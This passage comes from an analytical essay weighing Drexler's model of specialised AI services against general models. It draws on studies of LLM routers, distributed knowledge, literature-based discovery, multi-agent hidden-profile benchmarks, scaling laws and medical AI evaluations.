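| RouterDC | 32.0% | 54.9% | 15.3% | 2.2% | $0.07 |

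Lu and colleagues count GPT-5 as a router because OpenAI's product directed questions to different models in the GPT-5 family, but they also put GPT-5 at the top of their list of individual models. Microsoft's Azure-Router could choose models from the same family. It cost around a twenty-sixth as much as GPT-5, but its accuracy was about six percentage points lower, so someone who cared only about accuracy would have done better to use GPT-5 for everything.

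The open-source routers had older and weaker models to choose from, so comparing their scores with Azure-Router's doesn't measure how well they route. RouterDC, for example, had only small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A fairer comparison is between each router and the best model available to it. CARROT scored 67.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of its models, scored 67.7% alone. MIRT-BERT scored 66.9%, the same as its best model. The main benefit was lower cost. CARROT cost about 35% less than always using its strongest model, with less than a 2% loss of accuracy.

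MIRT-BERT came closest to perfect routing, with about 77% of the accuracy of a router that always picked a model with the right answer whenever there was one. MIRT-BERT was right on about 67% of the questions, so the perfect router would have been right on about 87%. Always using the best single model also gave 67%, so MIRT-BERT achieved essentially none of the 20-point improvement that perfect routing would have brought.

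That difference overstates how much more the models knew together than the best of them knew alone. MIRT-BERT had about 20 models to choose from, and many of the questions were multiple choice. If 20 models guessed independently at a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but a perfect router would still get credit for some lucky guesses that no real router could identify. It is unclear how much of the 20 points represents usable knowledge.

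Lu and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase questions, replace words with synonyms and add spelling mistakes, and found that these changes often altered which model a router picked. They asked the language model for extreme changes, so the test probably overstates the problem for ordinary users. Still, the paraphrases were supposed to keep the meaning, so a router that switched models was responding partly to the wording. The researchers suspect that the cause is BERT, the small language model that several of the routers use to embed questions.

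### What a router has to know

A model with broad knowledge does most of the work of recognising a text's subject before FlexOlmo's router matches the text to experts. When the router compares the vectors for a sentence about corrosion with its own eight vectors, those for the sentence have already passed through the rest of the network. The router itself seems to need as little subject knowledge as Drexler's chemical-plant manager. With eight experts, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers, it has about a million parameters, or 0.003% of the total.

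A router outside the network has to choose a model for each question itself. Shi and colleagues asked a general language model to choose among their public, maths, code and educational models. The maths model scored 50.4 on the maths tests, but the system scored 41.5 when OLMo 2 made the choice and 21.5 when Llama 3.1 did. Overall, both versions did worse than sending every question to the maths model. A question's subject can be hard to recognise, because a school maths problem may look like a story about buying apples.

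Once the router has identified the subject, it may still have to choose between services that differ in reliability, which takes another kind of knowledge. To decide whether a cheap model can answer a chemistry question, a router has to predict whether that model will make a mistake, and two questions with nearly the same wording can differ greatly in difficulty. Lu and colleagues found that current routers are poor at identifying when a smaller model is sufficient. A router that could always predict which answer would be right would need nearly as much knowledge as the models themselves.

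Developers can reduce the need to predict which model will succeed by checking answers afterwards. A router could send a programming task to a cheap model, run the resulting code, and try a stronger model only if the code failed. This works well when checking is much easier than doing the task, as it often is for code, but less well for translating a contract, because checking the translation takes a good knowledge of both legal systems.

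Belova and colleagues propose a router with a larger role, a small general language model that divides a complex question and sends the parts to specialised models. A question about a new drug might go partly to a model for biochemistry and partly to one for law. The general model would need to identify that a new drug raises legal questions even if the user hadn't mentioned any, though it wouldn't need knowledge of the relevant regulations.

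The dress dated to 1840 requires the same ability. A router that recognised a request to identify the dye would correctly send it to the chemical-analysis service. To discover the problem with the date, the router would also have to determine that the dye's history mattered and ask a second service about it, even though the family had not.

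## Combining knowledge held by different services

A better choice of service wouldn't help the family with the dress, because the problem with the date shows up only when something combines facts that three services hold separately.

### Distributed knowledge

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) studied networks of computers in which each machine knows only what it started with and what it has observed since. They say a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. If one member knows *p* and another knows that *p* implies *q*, the group has distributed knowledge of *q*, even if neither member knows *q*.

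If D*q* means that the group has distributed knowledge of *q*, S*q* that someone in the group knows it, and E*q* that everyone does, then

E*q* → S*q* → D*q* → *q*

The last arrow holds because Halpern and Moses count only true beliefs as knowledge. The archive service therefore knows only that the family's letter gives the date 1840, not that the dress dates from 1840.

Pooling means getting from D*q*, where the members' combined knowledge implies *q*, to S*q*, where at least one member knows *q*. Halpern and Moses call this "fact discovery", and their example is deadlock. Suppose program A is waiting for a file that B has locked, B is waiting for C, and C is waiting for A. Each program knows only which other program it is waiting for, so none of them knows that all three will wait forever. A detection program can find this out by collecting the three facts.

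The levels merge when all the processors share one memory and their knowledge is whatever that memory contains. They then all know anything that one of them knows. Services that keep their knowledge in separately trained weights have no such shared memory, so they have to exchange messages.

The definition also assumes a perfect reasoner who sees every consequence of the combined facts. In practice, a person or program has to choose the right question, send it to a service that can answer it, and identify the connection between the answers. For instance, if a coordinating program sent the history-of-science service only the question "What is mauveine?", it might receive the answer that mauveine is a purple dye and stop there.

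### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, found a medical example in 1986. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much, usually in the cold. *EpiphaNet* describes how a search for papers on the condition turned up a few reports that patients had thicker blood and stiffer red cells than other people. Papers on diet, which didn't mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson also noticed that patients' platelets tend to clump together and that an ingredient of fish oil reduces clumping.

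The two halves of the argument had been published in literatures that did not cite each other. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that researchers in such fields are unaware of one another, so a useful connection can go unnoticed even though anyone could look it up. Swanson found this connection by comparing paper titles by hand.

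This case resembles the example of *p* and *q*, but the inference is weaker because thick blood might be a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause, or fish oil might change it too little to matter. Together, the two literatures provided a good reason to run a trial.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take either fish oil, in 12 capsules a day, or olive oil as a placebo. According to PeaceHealth's *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, fish oil reduced the severity of the spasms in 5 of 11 people. It worked for people who had Raynaud's on its own but not for those whose symptoms came from another disorder. This is modest support from a small trial. The researchers said they ran the trial because the fatty acids in fish oil improve how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, so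 they may have reached the idea without Swanson.

Programs that search for such connections show how hard it is to recognise that two pieces of knowledge fit together. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked subjects by how many related terms they shared with Raynaud's, and fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* ranked fish oil higher, working only from records from before 1986. It trained a classifier to discard irrelevant linking terms and also filtered them by type, which cut them from 1,852 to 47 and raised fish oil from 128th place to 45th. Only six of the remaining terms were useful.

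Even with the better list, a researcher would have had to consider 44 other suggestions first. Swanson may have had an easier task than these programs. According to the ranking study, he didn't start from the disease alone and search for any possible treatment, and it's easier to check a link between two given subjects than to find the second subject.

Swanson's next case shows that knowledge can go unused even when someone already has it. In 1988 he reported eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency, and discussed the few papers that had linked the two directly. He recounts in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* that three of these papers had received two citations in total before 1988. Over the next ten years, about 57 articles cited them, and all but two of those articles also cited Swanson. A set of services could fail in the same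 way if one of them held the answer but was never queried for it.

### Why Drexler expects little trouble

Drexler's Future of Humanity Institute report gives a reason to think that most work requires little pooling of knowledge. He calls specialised fields "loosely-coupled" because they have little to do with one another, which also lets people train in them at the same time. He argues that the work divides in the same way, with most information staying inside each speciality, so a manager like the one in his chemical plant example needs little of it. A single system doing everything would have to reproduce these divisions internally, where they would be harder to see.

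An engineer choosing a pipe for a chemical plant needs to know the temperature, pressure and acidity of the liquid, but not how the reaction works. A chemist can send her those three numbers, and a manager can arrange this without understanding either field.

But suppose the liquid also contains a trace of chloride, which can crack stainless steel. The chemist knows about the chloride but thinks it harmless because it doesn't affect the reaction. The engineer knows what chloride does to steel but doesn't know the liquid contains any. The chemist knows *p*, the engineer knows "*p* implies *q*", and the pipe fails because the three numbers didn't include the chloride concentration.

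After the first cracked pipe, the company can add chloride to its list of standard questions. Drexler's argument works well for tasks like this once people have done them often enough to know what each specialist needs from the others, but it is weaker for new combinations. Before 1986, anyone counting citations would have concluded that research on fish oil and research on Raynaud's were loosely coupled. Two fields may lack contact because there is little to gain from combining them, or only because nobody has tried.

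### Who does the combining

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that even if each module works well, combining modules for a new task is difficult and needs a broad understanding of the world. An overseer that did this for any task would need extensive knowledge and planning ability. It might also have to run for a very long time to carry out complicated plans and monitor their progress.

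Ngo also doubted that many complex tasks divide neatly. His example was the post he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He had built up this impression from conversations, essays and background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services could jointly understand such ideas, or how a service that understood them would work with another that wrote the post.

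Ngo objected to requiring that each module have a job that people can specify or understand, because systems that learned their own representations had usually performed better than those with representations designed by people. His objection didn't rule out modules in a capable system, since a network might develop its own internal divisions during training.

Rohin Shah replied that a service can have broad understanding, and gave Drexler's example of translation. Ngo had guessed that Drexler would also propose building the overseer out of bounded services, and Shah said he would make that argument himself. This narrowed the disagreement to whether an overseer made of services could compete with one trained as a whole.

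In the reply, Shah shows that an overseer can be a service but concedes that some service in the set needs broad knowledge. Building the overseer from narrower services may avoid this, but then something has to combine them. This could be a fixed procedure, such as a simple program that collects a report from every service and passes them all to one reader. The program wouldn't need any knowledge of chemistry or history, though the reader would have to recognise which facts mattered.

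### Experiments with hidden information

Social psychologists use a task called the hidden profile to test whether groups pool what they know. The experimenter gives some facts to everyone and each of the other facts to only one person. The shared facts favour a wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by combining the unshared facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 such tasks for language models, called HiddenBench. In one, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. (An agent here is a copy of a language model that can exchange messages with the others.) All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and that a mudslide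 has blocked the walking trails there. Each agent has one further fact:

| Agent | Fact that only this agent has |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the level of the bridge to West City |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town |
| 4 | A large fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together mean the bridge will probably flood, and the last two suggest the tunnel is unusable. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. Nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

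Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups of agents averaged 30.1% correct after discussion. Single agents that had all the facts from the start averaged 80.7%, so most of the models could solve the tasks. The best groups, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 67.1%, 31 percentage points below a single agent using the same model with all the facts. Better reasoning by individual agents didn't reliably improve group results.

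People have trouble with these tasks too. On three of them, Li and colleagues compared human groups with groups of GPT-4.1 agents:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. Human organisations therefore share part of the models' failure, although they have procedures for reducing it.

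More discussion helped only up to a point. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20, perhaps because the agents were reinforcing a wrong consensus. Discussion also helped larger groups less, improving accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. The exact figures are uncertain because most group sizes were tested on just five to seven tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes. *Consilience* (2026), a later work on the same problem, also warns that adding agents or rounds does not guarantee better reasoning.

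To find out where the pooling of knowledge fails, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. In one version, a secretary agent summarised the discussion after each round. In another, for two rounds, each agent had to contribute one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, before summing up and voting. In the third, a program added everything an agent knew to its first message.

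| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Full disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When the program gave the agents every fact, they nearly always combined the facts correctly. Their earlier failures were mostly due to facts that no one had mentioned. Having the program share the facts mattered, because instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything themselves raised their accuracy only to 46.7% in a separate test on three tasks.

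These improvements may be larger than they would be across the whole benchmark. With ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1 got 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, but only 3.7% on the 18 tasks in this experiment. The benchmark's tasks are also designed to mislead, whereas in ordinary work the facts that everyone knows often point to the right answer. Most of the tasks came from a set of 200 that GPT-4.1 generated, from which Li and colleagues kept only the 57 that agents could usually solve with all the facts and rarely without them.

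Agents can easily disclose everything they know when each has only eight short facts. A chemistry service with a million facts of 20 words each would have to write 20 million words, so it would have to select what to report and would face the same difficulty as the chemist who left out the chloride. The procedure that asks for facts and objections is more practical for real services because it prompts each one to look for something that could overturn the current plan, without anyone having to know in advance what that is.

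### When one model has both facts

Combining knowledge can be difficult even for a general system, which holds all its knowledge in a single network. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that a language model can fail to combine facts it has learned separately.

The researchers invented 693 sets of three names, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. One set links Russ, his spouse Hay and the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on questions about the individual facts, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included questions that combined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 sets, which they had left out of the training data.

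The models had learned the individual facts perfectly. When they could write out their reasoning, they usually answered the test questions correctly by first naming the spouse and then the city. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

One possible explanation is the order in which a network looks up facts. It processes text through a series of layers, and information can't return to an earlier layer while the network is computing a word. If a model stored birth cities in layer 10 and marriages in layer 20, it would identify Hay too late to look up her city. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if storage order were the only problem, a random arrangement would put the facts in the right order about half the time. They tested the explanation by training Llama 3 to store marriages in its early layers and birth cities in later ones, but the model still couldn't answer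 directly.

The models could combine the facts without writing out their reasoning if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The complete failure may therefore be partly due to the artificial way the models learned the facts.

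A single model can have something like distributed knowledge within itself. When it writes down "Hay" as the result of one lookup, it can use that result in the next, just as one service could use a message from another. The general system still has an advantage, because it can query itself with little overhead and doesn't need to work out which service to contact.

But the wording of the test questions showed which facts to combine. The phrase "Russ's spouse", for example, makes it clear that the first step is to find the spouse. The family's question about the dye doesn't indicate that the date matters, so success on Balesni's questions is poor evidence that a general system would notice the problem with the dress.

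### When several agents beat one

Pooling knowledge also takes time and computation that a single agent could spend on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, a coordinator divided the task among other agents and checked their results. In the second, the agents debated. The third combined these two methods. In the fourth, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.

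They tested nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, and gave teams and single agents the same overall computing budget. These are the average success rates for single agents and for teams with a coordinator:

| Task | Single agent | Team with coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% |
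| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is well suited to being divided among several agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third examines its operations. The coordinator then combines their reports. A single agent did these tasks one after another and tended to cover each too thinly.

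In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before, and every agent can already see the same materials. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the work, although only the third was necessary. On this benchmark, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, in relative terms.

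Across all six benchmarks, the average difference in performance between teams and single agents was close to zero. Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because there were exceptions on both sides of it. On the office tasks, debating teams beat a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. On the command-line tasks, adding a coordinator worsened results even though single agents were well below the threshold.

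The experiments are a better test of dividing work than of pooling specialised knowledge, because the agents in a team usually ran on the same model and differed only in their roles. They had different information only when they had found different documents. In a small additional test on web research, coordinator-led teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model, while mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher. Teams of models trained in different fields would be the closest to Drexler's services, but Kim and colleagues leave them to future work.

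*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that adding agents helps at first and then hurts. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so going from four agents to eight would roughly quadruple it. An alternative is to give one agent a library of skills to use as needed. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that this can nearly match a team's performance with far fewer tokens. Once the library passes a certain size, the agent gets worse at choosing skills, mainly because some are easy to confuse. Arranging the skills in a hierarchy helps.

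### Errors and checking

Joining several services also gives errors more chances to spread. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each of which has to be right, and each service gets its step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

so nearly one task in five fails. With 50 steps, the chance of success is only 36%. A general system that works through the same steps with the same reliability has the same problem, but separate services may add further errors when one misunderstands what another has sent.

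Checking helps because it can stop an error before later steps depend on it. Suppose a checker catches a fraction *c* of the errors, never rejects a correct result, and sends each failed step back for one more attempt. A step that originally succeeded with probability *s* now succeeds with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c* × *s*

For *s* = 0.98, this gives:

| Errors the checker catches | One step succeeds | Ten steps succeed | Fifty steps succeed |
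|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 82% | 36% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98% | 89% |

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average when a coordinator or other agents checked the work, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are relatively easy to verify. Independent agents, whose work was not checked, made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. In the ten-step example, the average reduction would lower the error rate for each step from 2% to about 1.5% and raise the chance of completing all ten from 82% to 86%.

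Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

A checker catches fewer errors when it makes the same mistakes as the service it checks. If a model has learned a wrong date for mauveine, a second copy of that model will probably approve it. Services trained on different data might catch more errors, because they are less likely to share them.

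Pooling can also make a conclusion more reliable when it provides several separate reasons for it. Swanson found eleven connections between magnesium and migraine. Suppose each had only a 20% chance of being a real route by which magnesium affects migraine. If they were independent, the chance that at least one was real would be

1 − 0.8¹¹ = 0.91

The true figure would be lower if several connections depended on the same doubtful finding. Still, a mistake in one of eleven separate arguments matters much less than a mistake in one of ten steps that must all be right.

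Checking each step won't reveal a problem if nobody has asked the question that would expose it. A second chemist could confirm that the dye is mauveine, and a second archivist that the letter says 1840, without either noticing that the date is too early for the dye, which was first made in 1856.

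## General models compared with specialised ones

A general model avoids much of the trouble of passing facts between services, because one network holds them all. In his Future of Humanity Institute report, however, Drexler expected diminishing returns from applying one system's ability to generalise to "the full scope and qualitative diversity of human knowledge", though he gave no measurements. He called generality "a challenge, not a default", and in 2019 face recognition and image classification still used different networks.

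Developers have since trained single models on text about nearly everything, so researchers can now ask what a model loses by being broad, and whether specialised models still do better in their own fields.

### Transfer and interference

When a network learns two tasks at once, both adjust the same weights. Transfer happens when learning one task helps with the other. For example, a model that has learned the Spanish word *nación* should need few examples to learn the Portuguese *nação*. Interference happens when the tasks compete for room in the network or need different values of the same weight. "Gift" means a present in English but poison in German, so sentences in the two languages pull the word's vector in different directions.

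Languages are convenient for measuring both effects because researchers can add them one at a time. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using more than 400 languages.

To test a pair of languages, they trained one model on the target language alone and another on an equal mixture of the target and a helper language. They then counted how many tokens the mixed model needed to match the loss that the single-language model had reached after 42 billion. If it needed *T* billion, the score is

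(2 × 42 − *T*) / 42

A score of 0 means that the mixed model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the helper language made no difference. A score of 0.5 means that 63 billion tokens were enough. A score of −0.5 means that the model needed 105 billion, so the helper language hindered learning.

Close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. But the average score was negative, at −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, and Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language. Help was also often one-way, and across all the pairs, how much language A helped language B did not predict how much B helped A. Some of these scores are estimates, since Longpre and colleagues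 measured only 80 pairs directly.

### What breadth costs

With many languages in one model, the two effects are easier to separate. Longpre and colleagues fitted this formula to the loss on each language:

L = L∞ + A *K*^φ / *N*^α + B *K*^ψ / *D*^β

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the unavoidable part of the loss, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated. The middle term is the loss from too small a network, and the last is the loss from too little text.

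The estimated exponents, φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, imply that interference and transfer between languages both occur but are small. If a developer doubles the number of languages but keeps the same network size and the same amount of text per language, the middle term grows by a factor of 2^0.11, or 1.08, because more languages share the same network capacity. The last term shrinks to 2^−0.04, or 0.97, of its previous value because text in each language helps the model learn the others.

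A developer can cancel the interference by enlarging the network. According to Longpre and colleagues, a model that serves four times as many languages equally well needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text. The alternative is to divide the languages among four separate models, each the size of the original:

| | Original model | Four separate models | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
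| Languages served | *K* | 4*K* | 4*K* |
| Total parameters | 1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Total training text | 1 | 4 | 2.74 |
| Training computation | 1 | 4 | 3.84 |
| Computation per word in use | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The larger model takes slightly less computation to train than the four separate models combined and is much smaller, but it takes 40% more computation to run. By the same formula, a hundredfold increase in languages would require about 87 times the computation for training and three times as much to process each word. Training computation therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of languages, so returns are roughly constant, not diminishing as Drexler expected.

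Languages are an easy case, though, because a model can store a fact about corrosion once and use it in both French and Korean. Organic chemistry and customer relations have much less in common, and a set of unrelated fields might have a larger φ and a ψ closer to zero. The formula also describes average loss, which rare facts barely affect. A broad model could keep the same average loss in every field while losing some of a specialist's deep knowledge.

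### Programming contests

One way to look for such losses is to compare a specialist with a general model in the specialist's own field. In 2024 OpenAI entered the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils, with o1-ioi, a system its engineers had prepared for the event. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and a hand-designed procedure grouped them and chose which to submit.

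OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a general reasoning model, without any procedure designed for the contest. The model wrote only 1,000 programs per problem, yet it beat o1-ioi and passed the gold medal threshold with just 50 submissions.

During training, o3 learned a way to check its own work. It would write a second program that solved the problem by brute force, trying every possibility. This program was too slow to submit but easy to get right. If the two programs gave different answers on a small example, the faster one probably had a mistake. This check served much the same purpose as the procedure that OpenAI's engineers had designed by hand.

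The comparison is imperfect because o3 was a newer model trained on fresher data. It shows that a better general model can overtake an older specialised one, but not that specialising o3 would have been useless. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) got a gold-level result at the 2025 contest by adding a procedure of this kind to gpt-oss-120b, a general model with openly available weights. Their software generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn.

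Samadi and colleagues work for NVIDIA, which sells the processors that such a method uses heavily. Their result still suggests that contest-specific engineering can make up for some weakness in the underlying general model. The engineering adds a method for finding the best program among thousands, but the knowledge of programming comes from the general model in either case.

### Medicine

Researchers have compared general and specialised models most often in medicine, and their findings have changed over time. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that 345-million-parameter models trained on clinical notes did substantially better than much larger general models given only instructions and a few examples, so hospitals at the time had good reason to train their own.

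Two years later, the advantage had mostly gone. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on text from clinical practice and found that specialised medical models were no better than general ones. The best medical model, Google's 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, came 14th, although it beat some general models more than twice its size. *HIVMedQA* (2025) found much the same for questions about treating HIV, again with MedGemma as the exception. That paper suggests that models tuned on a narrow range of medical text lose some of the broad command of language they need to interpret an ambiguous case.

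*Medmarks* (2026) found that medical tuning improved models on most of its tests. It compared each tuned model with the general model it came from, whereas a rank of 14th is relative to every model available. The two results can both hold if tuning helps but the developers of medical models start from weaker general ones. Similarly, in translation, tuning let a Gemma model beat an untuned one more than twice its size. *Medmarks* predicts that tuning the best general models would improve them too.

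Doctors mostly use finished products rather than bare models, and two recent studies of such products reached opposite conclusions. In one, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude against OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two tools that answer clinicians' questions. The general models did better on exam questions, conversations about health and real questions from clinicians. Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026) quotes a further finding, that the clinical tools did about as well on the clinicians' questions as the AI summaries Google shows above its search results.

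In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American doctors to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written each one. The questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence, and each went to a doctor in the relevant specialty. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

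The first two columns of scores below come from the study by Vishwanath and colleagues, as reported in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The last column gives the accuracy ratings that Feng and colleagues collected. The two studies may have used different versions of the general models.

| System | Licensing exam | Health conversations | Doctors' ratings: wins minus losses |
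|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | above 89.6% | 88.0% | −21.1 |
| Gemini | 97.4% | 79.3% | −2.1 |
| Claude | above 89.6% | 77.0% | −1.5 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | +24.7 |
| UpToDate | 88.4% | 61.3% | – |

GPT led the conversations by a wide margin but came last in the doctors' ratings, perhaps partly because its answers were short. They were the shorter of the two in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

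Both studies have weaknesses. A reviewer of the first version of the study by Vishwanath and colleagues said its main observation might be right but found "fundamental flaws" in the design (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Feng and colleagues point out that the study used only 12 doctors, all from one institution, to grade the clinicians' questions. In Feng and colleagues' own study, OpenEvidence ran the survey and supplied most of the questions, and only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed it. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among doctors who had no account with it, and fell to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark.

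OpenEvidence's largest lead in the doctors' ratings, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources. Its advantage may therefore depend less on what its network has learned about medicine than on which documents it finds and how it uses them. The general models could also search the web, but they were given few instructions about how to answer a doctor. Feng and colleagues conclude that engineering for a particular group of users is worthwhile, but they do not conclude that general models are unable to do the job.

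The gains from such engineering can be small relative to the extra computation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which systems built around language models for clinical work were modestly more accurate than the models alone, but in some settings used more than ten times as many tokens. A doctor's preference for an answer also doesn't show that the answer helps the patient. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that independent evaluations are scarce and that there is little evidence on whether either kind of system improves patients' health.

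The general models the doctors rated, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, were current in June 2026. Newer ones have since come out, including some that beat the dedicated translators of late 2026 when they reasoned before translating. A medical tool can also switch to a newer general model, so a lead on either side may not last long.

### Proteins and borrowed tools

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the usual example of a specialised model outperforming general ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably not match a specialist at predicting the structures. The paper doesn't test a general system on the task, so this is a prediction. It is reasonable for models trained mainly on text, because AlphaFold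 learned from measured structures and the sequences of related proteins, and ordinary prose contains little of either. But developers could add such data to a general model's training, and its performance would then depend on how much training on other subjects helped or hindered its learning about proteins.

A general model may not need to learn to predict protein structures, because it can call AlphaFold. Suppose a biologist asks a general model how a mutation might affect a drug. The model could send the altered protein to AlphaFold, read the predicted structure and explain it. It would then be roughly as good as AlphaFold at predicting structures without having any of AlphaFold's knowledge in its own weights. Drexler expected this kind of arrangement, and predicted in his report that neural networks, like people, will use conventional software for physical models, graphics and symbolic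 mathematics.

When a general model scores well with tools, it matters which tools it used. A search engine or a program that runs code has no special knowledge of medicine or contest problems, so o3 still had to write the brute-force program and interpret a mismatch itself. AlphaFold, by contrast, supplies the hard part of the answer. A general model that depends on it is coordinating a set of services, and its success counts in favour of Drexler's model at least as much as against it.

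The simplest way to separate a model's contribution from a tool's is to test the model with and without the tool. *Medmarks* includes a test of medical calculations in which models have no calculator, so a model that passes must be able to do the arithmetic itself. The restriction helps distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that has only learned where to find it, although in practice any hospital would let its software use a calculator.

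### One large cost and many small ones

A general model could displace specialised models without outperforming all of them, because adapting one model many times may cost less than building many. Matthew Barnett made this argument in his essay updating Drexler's model. He imagined that automating a single task from scratch, such as translation, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion, but that developers could build a general model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for another $1 billion.

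| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

With specialised models, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and work slowly down the list. With a general model, they would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

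The same reasoning gives the number of tasks at which the two approaches cost the same. Let *F* be the one-time cost of the general (foundation) model, *s* the cost of building a separate system for one task, and *a* the cost of adapting the general model to one task. For *N* tasks, the totals are equal when *Ns* = *F* + *Na*, so

*N* = *F* / (*s* − *a*)

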